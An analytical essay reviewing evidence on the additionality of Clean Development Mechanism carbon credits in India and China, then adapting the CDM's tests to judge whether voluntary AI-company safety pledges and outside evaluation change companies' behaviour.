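Calel and colleagues chose India partly because experts had expected the CDM to do well there. The country had almost no wind power in 2000, and high construction costs seemed to be the main obstacle. The researchers therefore regard their result as close to the best the CDM could achieve. This is reasonable for power projects, but not for projects whose only income is credits, such as those that destroy HFC-23.

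The difference matters for their worldwide estimate of 6.1 billion tonnes of extra emissions, which extends the Indian result to every CDM project. A share taken from wind farms does not apply to waste-gas projects, which had earned more than half of all credits by mid-2013. The estimate also looks out of date. The 2025 article forecasts 10.65 billion credits by 2030, and 52% of that is 5.5 billion. The 6.1 billion figure seems to come from the 2021 version, which forecast 11.8 billion credits. By November 2025 the UN had issued only about 2.5 billion.

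In the 2021 version, Calel and colleagues say the method can be used elsewhere if some projects go ahead without the subsidy, and if researchers know which features make one project clearly more attractive than another and have data on those features. They suggest applying it to solar power, biofuels and grants to small businesses. Solar farms look like the easiest case, because sunshine, size and distance from the grid largely determine how profitable they are. Factory boiler replacements are much harder to rank, because the gain depends on the factory's fuel, its products and the state of its old equipment. Researchers have instead studied manufacturers by tracking their emissions over time.

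## Credited, rejected and non-applying factories in China and India

Unlike a wind farm, a factory exists before its project, so researchers can track its emissions from before it applied for credits until several years afterwards and compare them with those of similar factories that never applied. Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025), in *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, studied Chinese manufacturers this way and found that firms that sold credits emitted 49% more after starting their projects. Most of the detail is in a draft with the same title, Chen, Ryan and Xu (2024). Some figures differ in the 2025 version, mainly the share of the rise that the projects caused.

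### The matched data

Developers had to publish a project file before the Board ruled on it, so the UN also has records of projects that never earned credits. Chen and colleagues collected records of 1,259 Chinese projects of the kinds that manufacturers carry out. They looked up the companies by hand in two Chinese databases, one with the fuel use of the largest industrial firms from 2001 to 2010 and the other with sales, wages and assets. Half of the 620 firms in their sample for studying approvals planned to use waste heat or gas, and most of the rest planned to burn biomass, save energy or switch fuels. About a third of the firms supplied electricity or heat, and nearly another third made cement, glass and similar materials.

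The Board registered 704 of the 1,259 projects, or 56%. Developers submitted only 738 to the Board, which registered 95% of them. The other 521 stopped earlier, either at the validator or because the company gave up. Chen and colleagues treat all the unregistered firms as rejected, because they think validators turned away projects the Board would have refused. But some of these firms probably dropped out for other reasons. Only 38% of projects dated 2008 reached the Board, compared with 89% of those dated 2012, the last year before the European Union stopped accepting credits from most new projects. Developers hurrying to meet that deadline seems a likelier explanation for the rise than validators becoming more lenient.

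Firms that stated a higher return were less likely to get credits. The draft's introduction gives a fall in the chance of approval of 4.4 percentage points for each standard deviation of return. Its main text gives 7 points for a rise in the return from 15% to 23%, which fits the published coefficients better. Either figure suggests that validators and the Board tried to screen out profitable projects, though the effect is modest next to the sample's average approval rate of 57%. The stated return seems to include income from credits, which the CDM's investment test leaves out.

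Timing had a larger effect. A firm's chance of approval rose by about 33 percentage points for each extra year between publishing the project file and the expected start of credits, or by 26 points for each standard deviation increase in that gap. The rules favoured developers who had considered the CDM early, and a long gap made that easier to show.

### Emissions after the project started

The average credited firm emitted about 1.1 million tonnes a year, while other firms in the same industries and provinces averaged 35,000. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each applicant with the three non-applicants whose emissions had been closest to its own in the four years before the project. They measured how much more the applicant's emissions changed than those of the three matched firms, allowing for trends in each industry.

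| Change relative to similar non-applicants | Credited firms | Rejected firms |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | +49% | +25% |
| 95% range for emissions | +18% to +88% | +2% to +51% |
| Sales | +57% | +27% |
| Emissions per unit of output | −9%, not clearly different from zero | −1% |
| Change forecast in project files | −12% | −30% |

The forecast in the project files was an overall cut in emissions of about 20%, but emissions rose because the firms produced more. The gap between credited and rejected firms is uncertain, since one this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

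A firm's emissions can rise even if its credits are sound. Suppose a cement works that emits 100,000 tonnes a year is about to expand by half. If it installs equipment that cuts emissions per tonne of cement by 12%, it will emit 132,000 tonnes a year instead of 150,000. The equipment saves 18,000 tonnes a year, even though the firm's emissions rise by 32%.

The last two rows of the table are therefore more useful than the first. For credited firms, the 95% range for the change in emissions per unit of output runs from a 21% fall to a 5% rise, which includes both no change and the 12% cut these firms had forecast.

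The data may also miss some savings, because Chen and colleagues calculated emissions from the fuel that firms burned. Many waste-heat systems generate electricity that a factory would otherwise buy, so the saving happens at a power station and does not show up in the factory's fuel use.

### The model, step by step

These comparisons cannot show how many firms needed the credits, because a company that expects to grow has more reason to buy efficient equipment in the first place. To estimate the number, Chen and colleagues built a model of the choices that firms and the Board make:

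1. A firm can buy equipment that makes its fuel go further. It knows what the equipment would cost and how fast its own business is about to grow.
2. It decides whether to apply for credits, which costs money.
3. The Board, which in the model includes the validators, knows what such equipment costs on average and gets a noisy signal of this firm's cost. It knows nothing about the firm's growth, so it works out the return at the firm's present size.
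4. The Board rejects the project if the return looks too high. The estimated limit is about 15%, including credit income.
5. The firm decides whether to invest, with or without the credits.

Let F be the cost of the equipment, b the yearly saving, c the yearly credit income, and T the number of years the project lasts after discounting. Firms then fall into three groups:

- T × b ≥ F: the firm would invest anyway
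- T × b < F ≤ T × (b + c): the firm is additional
- F > T × (b + c): the firm would not invest even with credits

In an invented example, a factory can buy a waste-heat system for 10 million. At its present size the system saves 0.8 million a year, the credits are worth 0.3 million a year, and T is 10. The savings are worth 8 million, too little to justify the purchase, but credits raise the total to 11 million, so the factory is additional. A second factory has the same figures but expects to grow by 40%. Its savings are worth 11.2 million, so it would buy the system anyway. The Board calculates savings of 8 million for both factories and cannot tell them apart.

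Chen and colleagues checked the approvals to support the assumption about growth, and found that a firm's past growth in emissions had no significant effect on its chance of registration. Other parts of the model are harder to test. They chose four values (the average and spread of firms' growth, the accuracy of the Board's signal, and the Board's limit) so that the model reproduced four measured numbers: the growth of credited, rejected and non-applying firms, and the approval rate. Four unknowns can fit four numbers exactly, so none of those numbers is left to check the model against.

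### Who needed the credits

The approval rate, the effect of stated returns and the changes in emissions are measurements, but the shares of firms that needed credits depend on the model. The table divides 100 simulated firms by what they did and whether they needed credits.

| | Would invest anyway | Additional | Would never invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited | 5.4 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Rejected | 6.8 | 6.2 | 0 |
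| Never applied | 4.0 | 12.4 | 55.4 |
| All firms | 16.2 | 28.4 | 55.4 |

By this estimate, 64% of credited firms were additional. The Board rejected 39% of the additional firms that applied, and 44% of all additional firms never applied. These shares come from the 2024 draft, which gives them no margin of error, and may have changed in the 2025 version. They depend partly on the gap in growth between credited and rejected firms, which is uncertain.

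In the model, about 64% of the firms that received credits were additional, the same share as if the Board had drawn lots among all the firms willing to carry out a project with credits. Among applicants, the Board did better than chance, approving 61% of the additional firms and 44% of those that would have invested anyway. But 75% of the firms that would have invested anyway applied, against 56% of the additional firms, so about a third of each group ended up with credits.

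### Why a stricter threshold changes little

When Chen and colleagues made the Board's limit stricter or looser in the model, the number of credits changed a great deal. But the share going to firms that would have invested anyway stayed at about 30%, falling only slightly as the limit became stricter. A buyer therefore paid 1.4 to 1.6 times the listed price for each credit from a firm that would not have invested otherwise.

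A stricter limit rejects more firms whose costs look low, and these are often the firms that would invest anyway. But it also makes applying riskier for everyone, and additional firms are more easily deterred because they have less to gain. If the Board approves the first invented factory, the factory gains 1 million, since its project is worth 11 million and costs 10 million. The growing factory gains all 3 million of its credit income. If applying costs 0.5 million, the first factory applies only when its chance of approval is above 50%, and the growing factory applies at any chance above 17%. A stricter limit that lowers the chance from 60% to 40% would therefore stop the first factory from applying but not the growing one. In the model, the two effects of a stricter limit roughly balance.

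The Board would do better with more information about each firm, especially about its growth. The CDM's successor has a tougher sensitivity analysis, which works mostly like a stricter limit. But it also requires the data to match what the company showed its lenders, which could provide new information because a loan application is likely to include a sales forecast.

### What the projects did to emissions

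In the 2025 version, Chen and colleagues attribute 35 of the 49 points of growth to selection, meaning that firms about to grow were more likely to apply and win approval. They attribute the other 14 to the projects. In the 2024 draft, they attributed 40 points to selection and 9 to the projects. In both versions, more efficient equipment lowers a firm's costs, so it cuts its prices, sells more and burns more fuel.

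The size of this effect depends on strong assumptions. According to the 2024 draft, the average project let a firm produce about 2.7% more from the same inputs. The researchers assumed, rather than estimated, that a 1% price cut raises sales by 4%. Emissions then rise by 1.027³ − 1, or about 8%. If a 1% price cut raised sales by only 2%, and the gain from the project stayed the same, emissions would rise by 2.7%.

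The model also assumes that a more efficient firm spends the same share of its costs on fuel as before. An appendix to the 2024 draft relaxes this. For each 1% gain in fuel efficiency, emissions then change by

(γ − 1) + (η − γ) × s percent

where γ measures how easily a firm can replace fuel with other inputs, η is the response of sales to price, and s is the share of fuel in costs. The main model sets γ to 1 and η to 4, so with a fuel share of 20% emissions rise by 0.6%. If γ is 0.5, they rise by 0.2%, and if the fuel share is also only 10%, they fall by 0.15%. Chen and colleagues defend γ = 1 by pointing to the flat emissions per unit of sales, but those measurements are too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall.

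In the 2024 draft's model, the credited firms' extra growth adds only about 2 million tonnes a year to China's manufacturing emissions, because some of that growth was sales taken from other firms. Forecast cuts for the 704 registered projects totaled roughly 106 million tonnes a year, based on an average of 150,000 tonnes per project. If the model is right, nearly all the harm came from buyers who used the credits to emit more.

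*Paying to pollute* (VoxDev, 2025) estimates that trading a credit gains the Chinese firm $7 and the European buyer $14, against climate damage of $89, for a net loss of $68. It puts the total loss at about $65 billion, which implies about 960 million credits, or nine years of credits at the forecast rate. The total may be too high, because firms received about a third fewer credits than they had forecast.

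### Indian manufacturers

Liu and Martin (2016), in *I'm Sitting This One Out*, made a similar comparison in India. They identified 291 manufacturers that had applied to the CDM, 124 of which had at least one project approved, and more than 3,000 that had not applied. They counted emissions from fuel and electricity, and from the limestone used in cement. They compared each credited firm with up to ten firms in the same industry that had similar capital and emissions per unit of output in 2003. As a check, they ran regressions that controlled for firms' characteristics before the CDM.

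As in China, the applicants were larger than other firms and were already expanding. Liu and Martin suggest that either efficient equipment is cheaper to install when a firm is building anyway, or firms applied to the CDM with investments they had already planned.

By 2012, credited firms emitted 35% less per unit of output than the matched firms, and 50% less in the regressions. Their total emissions did not change significantly, because they also produced more. The regression estimate for total emissions is compatible with anything from a 60% fall to a 50% rise, so it does not contradict the Chinese figure.

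Results varied a lot by type of project. Emissions per unit of output fell sharply at firms that saved energy or sold surplus power to the grid. Total emissions rose at firms that switched fuels or blended additives into cement, and Liu and Martin consider these projects the least likely to be additional. Some of the falls look too large for a project to have caused. The estimated fall for energy-saving firms in 2012 is 82%, but a typical project improves one boiler or one process. The comparison group may explain this, since even after matching, the typical credited firm had emitted about eleven times as much as the firms it was compared with.

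If rejected Indian applicants had planned to carry out their projects anyway, their emissions per unit of output should have fallen without credits. These showed no clear change, while total emissions rose, so Liu and Martin found no evidence that the rejected projects were non-additional. In the Chinese model, by contrast, about half of the rejected firms went ahead anyway. The measurements from the two countries are similar, however, since rejected Chinese firms also grew without becoming clearly more efficient.

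The study also shows why many additional firms might not apply. Registration cost about $200,000, while a typical energy-saving project would earn $20,000 to $100,000 a year at $3 a credit. Liu and Martin give the example of Anil Products, a starch factory in Gujarat that expected credits worth $30,000 to $50,000 a year for improving its steam system. To show that it faced a barrier, the company argued that other starch makers had taken fewer measures and that it had made only smaller investments of this kind. A company that had decided to make a larger investment anyway could have made the same argument.

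Jaraitė, Kurtyka and Ollivier (2022), in *Take a ride on the (not so) green side*, also studied Indian manufacturers. They compared credited firms, whose projects started in different years, with each other before and after the projects. They also compared them with matched firms that never had a project. After the projects, the credited firms' sales, energy use and emissions all rose, and their emissions per unit of sales did not change. The only sign of cleaner production was a small fall in the carbon content of their energy, which appeared only in the comparison with matched firms. In an earlier working paper on the same question, the three researchers had found lower emissions per unit of output and no effect on total emissions.

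| Study | Total emissions of credited firms | Emissions per unit of output or sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, China | Up 49% | No clear change |
| Liu and Martin, India | No clear change | Down |
| Jaraitė and colleagues, India, working paper | No change | Down |
| Jaraitė and colleagues, India, published version | Up | No change |

No study found that credited firms reduced their total emissions, and the three that report sales or output found that credited firms expanded. The studies' results differ on whether the firms became cleaner, which matters more for additionality. For India, the result seems to depend on the method, since the same three economists found in one analysis that the firms became cleaner and in another that they did not.

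### Factories compared with wind farms

The Chinese model implies that 64% of credited factories were additional, whereas according to Calel and colleagues at least 52% of the credits for Indian wind went to farms that were not additional. The type of project may explain part of the gap. By the 2024 draft's estimate, a Chinese factory spent 23 times as much on its equipment as it expected to earn from credits each year. Its expected annual credit income was therefore about 4.3% of the equipment's cost, compared with 1.1% for the hypothetical wind farm. By the signal-to-noise argument, credits were more likely to decide an investment in a factory than in a wind farm.

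*The Additionality of Carbon Offsets in the Chinese Wind Sector*, a conference abstract, supports the view that the sector matters more than the country. It reports very similar returns for Chinese wind farms inside and outside the CDM, and concludes that companies would have built many of the credited farms anyway. However, it is unclear which uncredited farms it used, since Calel and colleagues could find none in China. Moreover, Cames and colleagues gave waste-heat projects, which make up half of the Chinese factory sample, the same low grade as wind.

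The wind percentage is a minimum, while the factory percentage is a best estimate that could be too high or too low. The two studies' findings on how well the CDM chose projects are closer than these percentages suggest, because in both studies the approved projects were about as likely to be additional as projects chosen at random.

Both studies use the word "additional" in the CDM's sense. A wind farm's credits are usually sound if the farm is additional, because its power replaces power from coal or gas. In the factory model, being additional is not enough, because a factory that buys efficient equipment thanks to the credits then expands and emits more. The 64% is therefore the share of firms that changed their investment plans, and in the model even those firms did not cut their emissions.

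## Which tests could be used on AI safety pledges

The comparisons of wind farms and factories worked because hundreds of companies faced the same decision and many of them never received credits. But only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and most of them have signed at least one safety pledge. The CDM's steps can show different things about a pledge depending on what the companies promised and what the law already requires of them.

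### What AI developers have promised

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish frameworks stating what level of risk they would treat as intolerable and how they would keep their models below it. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below that level. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

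Outside testing is a common thread in the pledges, but the wording varies a good deal.

| Date | Who promised | Promise about outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Four developers, at the Bletchley summit | Open their systems to testing before release |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies, in Seoul | Consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate" |
| September 2026 | Anthropic alone | Give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's |
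| September 2026 | Six companies, at the White House | Work with independent auditors or evaluators |
| November 2026 | Nine or ten companies, in Paris | Support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the White House accord is voluntary and that its terms include internal controls and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

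Under the Paris agreement (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training. The Dutch government lists nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists ten, adding Sakana AI of Japan.

Companies have also withdrawn promises. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, committed it to stop training or releasing a model if its safeguards were not good enough for what the model could do. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace.

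Some jurisdictions legally require about as much as the pledges do, and others require less. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which commits signatories to using outside evaluators, with some exceptions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but they need not use any. The United States has no federal equivalent.

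Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Paris declaration requires a company to show that a promised measure is new. The Paris wording suggests that existing measures can count, since developers agree to support outside evaluation in a manner "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The CDM tests were designed for projects such as power plants and factories, so they need some adaptation to apply to such a promise. The numerical examples that follow are invented.

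### What replaces the credit

A company that signs a pledge receives no credits to sell, so a measure is additional if the company would not take it without the pledge or agreement.

The cost of breaking a promise takes the place of the income from credits. Let V be what the measure is worth to the company without the pledge, after subtracting its costs. Let P be what the company would lose in trust, staff or political goodwill if it signed and then did not take the measure. Companies then fall into three groups, much like the factories in the Chinese model:

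- V ≥ 0: the company takes the measure anyway
- −P ≤ V < 0: the company takes the measure because of the pledge
- V < −P: the company breaks the promise

A joint agreement can also raise V, because a precaution costs a company less when its rivals take it too. So an agreement might change a company's behaviour even if nobody would notice a breach.

Outsiders learn something about P only when a company breaks or withdraws a promise. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four Bletchley developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). They may have thought a breach would do them little harm, or they may have been late. Anthropic suffered some harm from dropping its pause commitments. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the organisers of a public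 statement calling the company unsafe had cited the decision. Anthropic presumably expected criticism and judged it less harmful to the company than keeping the commitments.

AI safety pledges earn no credits, which also changes what companies have reason to claim. A CDM developer had to argue that its project was financially unattractive without credits, whereas an AI company wants customers and regulators to believe that it would test its models even without a pledge. It therefore has less reason than a wind developer to understate what the testing is worth to it, but it also has no reason to publish a calculation of that value.

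A non-additional credit from a wind farm raised emissions because somebody used it to exceed an emissions limit. A non-additional pledge does similar harm only if somebody gives something up in return. Suppose five of 12 developers already use outside testers, and a government is preparing a law that would require all 12 to use them. The government drops the law in exchange for a pledge that all 12 sign, but the pledge persuades only two more developers to use outside testers. Seven developers then use them, instead of 12.

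### The alternatives and the law

The steps can only be applied to a specific measure. Suppose that before releasing its most capable model yet, a company gives outside evaluators four weeks with the model and lets them publish what they find. The alternatives under Step 1 include testing only in-house, bringing in outside evaluators after the release, and doing what the pledge requires without having signed it.

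Next, the analyst removes every alternative that breaks the law. In California, testing only in-house stays on the list, since a company can lawfully report that no outsider took part. The answer is less clear in the European Union. The AI Act itself does not require outside evaluators, but a company that relies on the code of practice has already undertaken to use them in most cases. For that company, repeating the promise in a later declaration probably adds little in Europe.

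American rules are harder to check because the White House is not publishing its framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). If that framework in practice makes companies submit their models to testing, an outsider could not tell which tests go beyond what it requires.

Pledges also overlap. Anthropic had promised outside evaluation on its own and in the White House accord before it signed in Paris. If the baseline includes those earlier promises, the Paris signature adds nothing on this point, but if it includes no pledges, the three together might have changed a great deal. Analysts therefore have to say which earlier promises belong to the baseline, or they can reach opposite answers from the same facts. The Executive Board settled a similar question about subsidies by choosing a cut-off date.

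### The investment test

An outside test takes staff time and computing power, and the company loses sales if the release has to wait. Confidential information could also leak, or the evaluators could find something that delays the release further. But testing appeals to customers who prefer a tested model, and it lowers the chance of an expensive failure.

Suppose outside testing has a direct cost of 3 million and delays the release by two weeks, with 10 million in profit lost each week. The testing wins contracts worth 8 million. It also lowers the chance of an incident that would cost 200 million by five percentage points, which is worth 10 million on average. The total cost is 23 million and the total benefit is 18 million, so V is −5 million and the measure passes the investment test. If breaking the pledge would cost the company 6 million, the company goes ahead with the testing because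 of the pledge.

| Change | Net value of outside testing |
|---|---|
| None | −5 million |
| Evaluators work alongside the in-house testers, so the delay is one week | +5 million |
| The chance of an incident falls by eight points | +1 million |
| A rival is about to release a model, so each week costs 15 million | −15 million |

The CDM's required sensitivity analysis would not help much here, because ordinary uncertainty about any of these inputs is enough to reverse the result. A wind developer could at least support its inputs with a turbine contract and wind measurements, but no contract fixes the chance of an AI incident, and a company's estimate of that chance is likely to depend on whether it wants to run the test.

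The company also holds all the figures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has had closer access to Anthropic than most outsiders. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had asked METR to look at safety, so the review didn't cover sales forecasts or the cost of a delay, which a company guards at least as closely as safety information.

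More access did not make more evidence public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and state that it had relied on redacted material, so readers know roughly where evidence is missing. But unlike a critic of a wind farm's project file, they cannot redo the reasoning.

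An outsider who sees the underlying data can catch mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it noticed that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied partly on other evidence. A CDM validator could likewise have approved a project with an inadequate file, relying partly on other evidence, which is one reason approval is weak evidence of the file's quality.

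The CDM's successor asks validators to compare a claim with what managers saw, and evaluators inside an AI company might be able to do the same for pledges. If board papers show that the company had already decided on outside testing before it made a pledge, the pledge was not the reason for the testing. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR access like an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). But evaluators would need permission to look for such board papers and to publish what they found, and Anthropic describes their job as assessing risk. Anthropic also kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

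The evaluators' independence matters for the same reason as the validators' did. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors.

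### The claim that rivals would overtake a cautious company

Companies are most likely to name competition as the barrier. If one developer spends four weeks testing a model and its rivals do not, the rivals release first.

Much of this is a cost, and under the Board's 2009 rule an obstacle that money can remove belongs in the investment analysis. In the example, the 10 million a week already includes the lost sales, so counting them again as a barrier would give the company two chances to pass with the same argument. That leaves the barrier step with claims the investment analysis doesn't count. A company might say that a developer that falls behind once can't catch up, or that its caution would just let careless developers take the market.

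Suppose an analyst accepts such a claim. The tool requires that an alternative remain open, and one does, because competition does not prevent the company from testing in-house. The mechanism must also relieve the barrier. A lone pledge fails this requirement because it does not slow the company's rivals. A joint agreement can pass if the rivals the company fears sign it and keep to it. Such an agreement fits the barrier test better than most CDM projects did, because it acts directly on the barrier.

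The Paris declaration only partly passes. Stanciuc reports that Google, Meta and China did not sign. The declaration gives some reassurance to a signatory that worries mainly about OpenAI or Anthropic, but none to one that worries about Google. Even the reassurance about other signatories is limited, because each can decide when outside evaluation is "appropriate".

Companies had published evidence of this barrier before anyone needed it for an additionality test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly allowed Anthropic to lower its required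 safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

These clauses are better evidence than a consultant's paragraph in a project file, because the companies wrote them for other purposes. They show that the companies expected their rivals' conduct to matter, but not that either company would have relaxed its safeguards. The words "may" and "might" don't commit a company to anything, and a careful lawyer would include such a clause whatever the company intended. The clauses also concern safeguards for dangerous models, so applying them to a four-week test is an extrapolation.

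Companies' later actions are more informative. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally and cited competition, as one would expect if the barrier to pausing was real. In the same year its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged every frontier company to embed outside evaluators. In that essay, which Gyges quotes, he wrote that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now". So competition did not prevent outside evaluation at Anthropic. A barrier can therefore block one safety measure but not another at the same company, and a claim that competition makes safety measures impossible in general should fail the test.

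Slowing development is a less clear case. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, although Amodei had called for a slowdown. This is equally consistent with a company that wants to slow down but cannot do so alone and with one that does not want to slow down. However, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some training after a series of incidents, without waiting for a joint agreement, which counts against both readings.

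### Counting who already does it

The common-practice test does not require confidential company figures. Suppose that 12 companies develop frontier models and that five of them used outside testers before the pledge. The other seven did not, so F is 1 − 7/12, or 0.42. Because F is above 0.2 and more than three companies already used outside testers, the practice was common, and a pledge to adopt it is not additional.

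The result of the common-practice test depends on the date of the count and whether it includes signatories. The CDM excluded credited projects, and the same rule would exclude companies that have signed the pledge.

| When and whom the analyst counts | Companies counted | Already testing | F | Common practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pledge, everyone | 12 | 5 | 0.42 | Yes |
| After nine sign, including the five, non-signatories only | 3 | 0 | 0 | No |
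| After all 12 sign, non-signatories only | 0 | 0 | Undefined | Cannot tell |
| After all 12 sign and start testing, everyone | 12 | 12 | 1 | Yes |

In the second row, a practice that five companies had followed for years looks unheard of. The third row leaves no comparison group, as happened when every new wind farm in a country joined the CDM. The last row can overstate how common the practice would have been without the pledge, because the seven companies that started testing after the pledge may have done so because of it. Only the first row answers the question, and nobody can reconstruct it later unless someone recorded what each company was doing before the signing.

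The limits are also crude with so few companies. F is 0.17 if two of the 12 already test and 0.25 if three do, so three would exceed the 20% limit. But the practice counts as common only if more than three companies are similar, so a fourth is needed. Under the successor's rules, which waive the limit only when there are fewer than two similar cases, three would be enough for the practice to count as common.

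With real numbers, F also depends heavily on the comparison group. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. If the comparison group is the 16 companies that first signed in Seoul, and nobody else had a similar assessment, F is 4/16, or 0.25, and the practice counts as common. Adding four of the organisations that later joined the list lowers F to 0.20, so the practice no longer counts as common. If the group is the handful of companies with the most capable models, F is close to 1. This last group makes most sense for judging a leading developer, since a small company with no frontier model has nothing comparable to submit.

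The pilot also comes closer to a real comparison, because Google and Meta took part about eight months before the Paris declaration, which neither signed. Outsiders could therefore assess large developers without that agreement. However, both companies had signed in Seoul, so their participation doesn't show what companies would do with no pledges at all.

The ranking method that Calel and colleagues used for Indian wind farms would avoid the need for a limit. If a company that has not signed a pledge uses outside testers, then a signatory for which testing is cheaper and more valuable would have used them without the pledge. Applying the method requires knowing which features make testing more attractive. Higher wind speed simply makes a wind farm more attractive, but a company's features can have mixed effects. A company with many corporate customers gains more from a tested model, but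 it may also lose more from each week of delay.

### Deciding what counts as the same measure

A CDM developer could often pass the common-practice test by defining its technology narrowly. "Outside testing" can be defined at least as flexibly, as METR's work in 2026 illustrates.

| Work by METR | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February to March | Assessment of risks from AI agents used inside the companies | No other important redactions, except where the report says so |
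| Review of Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, October | High access to the company's internal evidence | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and METR could disclose this |

None of the three exactly matches the four-week test defined above. The pilot covered AI agents that companies use internally, and the review dealt with a document. Outside testing was common among leading developers by early 2026 if any contact with an outside evaluator counts, but it may have been confined to one company if evaluators must have access like an employee's. A company that wanted its pledge to look ambitious would choose the narrow definition, and so would a government that wanted its summit to look successful.

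The successor's tool addresses this problem by not letting the party that benefits from the definition write it. For AI safety pledges, someone other than the signatories would specify, before they sign, which models the measure covers, how long testers have, what they can see and whether they can publish. The Paris declaration shows how much work that would be. Its first strategic commitment is to establish a common framework for evaluating models, so in November 2026 the signatories promised to support evaluations whose content they had not yet agreed on.

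Setting the definition once is not enough if a company can revise it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to the company's policy since the previous report, including updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. There may be good technical reasons for both. But an analyst who compares a company's conduct with its current policy, instead of the version in force when it made the pledge, will miss any change that made the policy easier to meet.

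The baseline date also needs care. Amodei had announced the plan for embedded evaluators by mid-September 2026, the White House accord followed on 29 September, Anthropic gave METR access in October, and the Paris signing was on 9 November. A count made the day before Paris would show that Anthropic already did more than the declaration requires. But companies know about a summit months ahead, and some may adopt a measure early to have something to announce. The baseline should therefore date from before the negotiations, although the comparison will then also count changes that had nothing to do with them. The records also have to be reliable, since some CDM developers reportedly backdated the documents for the original date check.

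### Discounting pledges that change nothing

One view is that governments should give a pledge no weight unless it is additional. The argument for this rests on a hypothetical case in which ministers host a summit, companies sign a pledge, and the government cites the number of signatures as a reason to delay legislation. If most signatories were only describing what they already did, the public has gone without a law and gained little in return. Counting how many companies already do what a pledge asks costs little, and requiring that count before anybody claims progress would reveal the pledges that change the least.

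This would put companies that act early at a disadvantage. Anthropic would get no credit under the Paris declaration for using outside evaluators, because it started before signing, while a company that had refused evaluators until November would count as a success. A developer that expected such a rule would do better to delay its precautions until the next summit. An early baseline would remove that incentive, but it would also count some measures that companies would have taken anyway, as the CDM's cut-off date for subsidies does.

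Stricter terms for signatories would not necessarily help either. In the model of Chinese factories, a stricter limit on returns also discouraged the firms that needed the credits. The companies a pledge can influence are those that could decide either way on testing, and they may be the first to refuse stricter terms. Companies that already find testing worthwhile would sign anyway.

### Pledges that stop companies backing out

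Some would value a pledge even if every signatory already does what it promises. The CDM tested whether an investor would build a project, such as a wind farm, without carbon credits, and the investor makes that decision once. A company decides whether to follow a safety practice with every new model, and can drop the practice at any time. The counterfactual is therefore what the company would do in later years without the pledge, which can't be measured by counting how many signatories already comply on the day of signing.

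Suppose that each of the five companies already using outside testers has a 20% chance each year of stopping. After three years, an average of 5 × 0.8³, or about 2.6, would still be using them. If the pledge lowers the yearly chance to 5%, about 4.3 would be. The pledge would therefore account for about 1.7 of the companies still using outside testers, even though it failed the common-practice test at the start.

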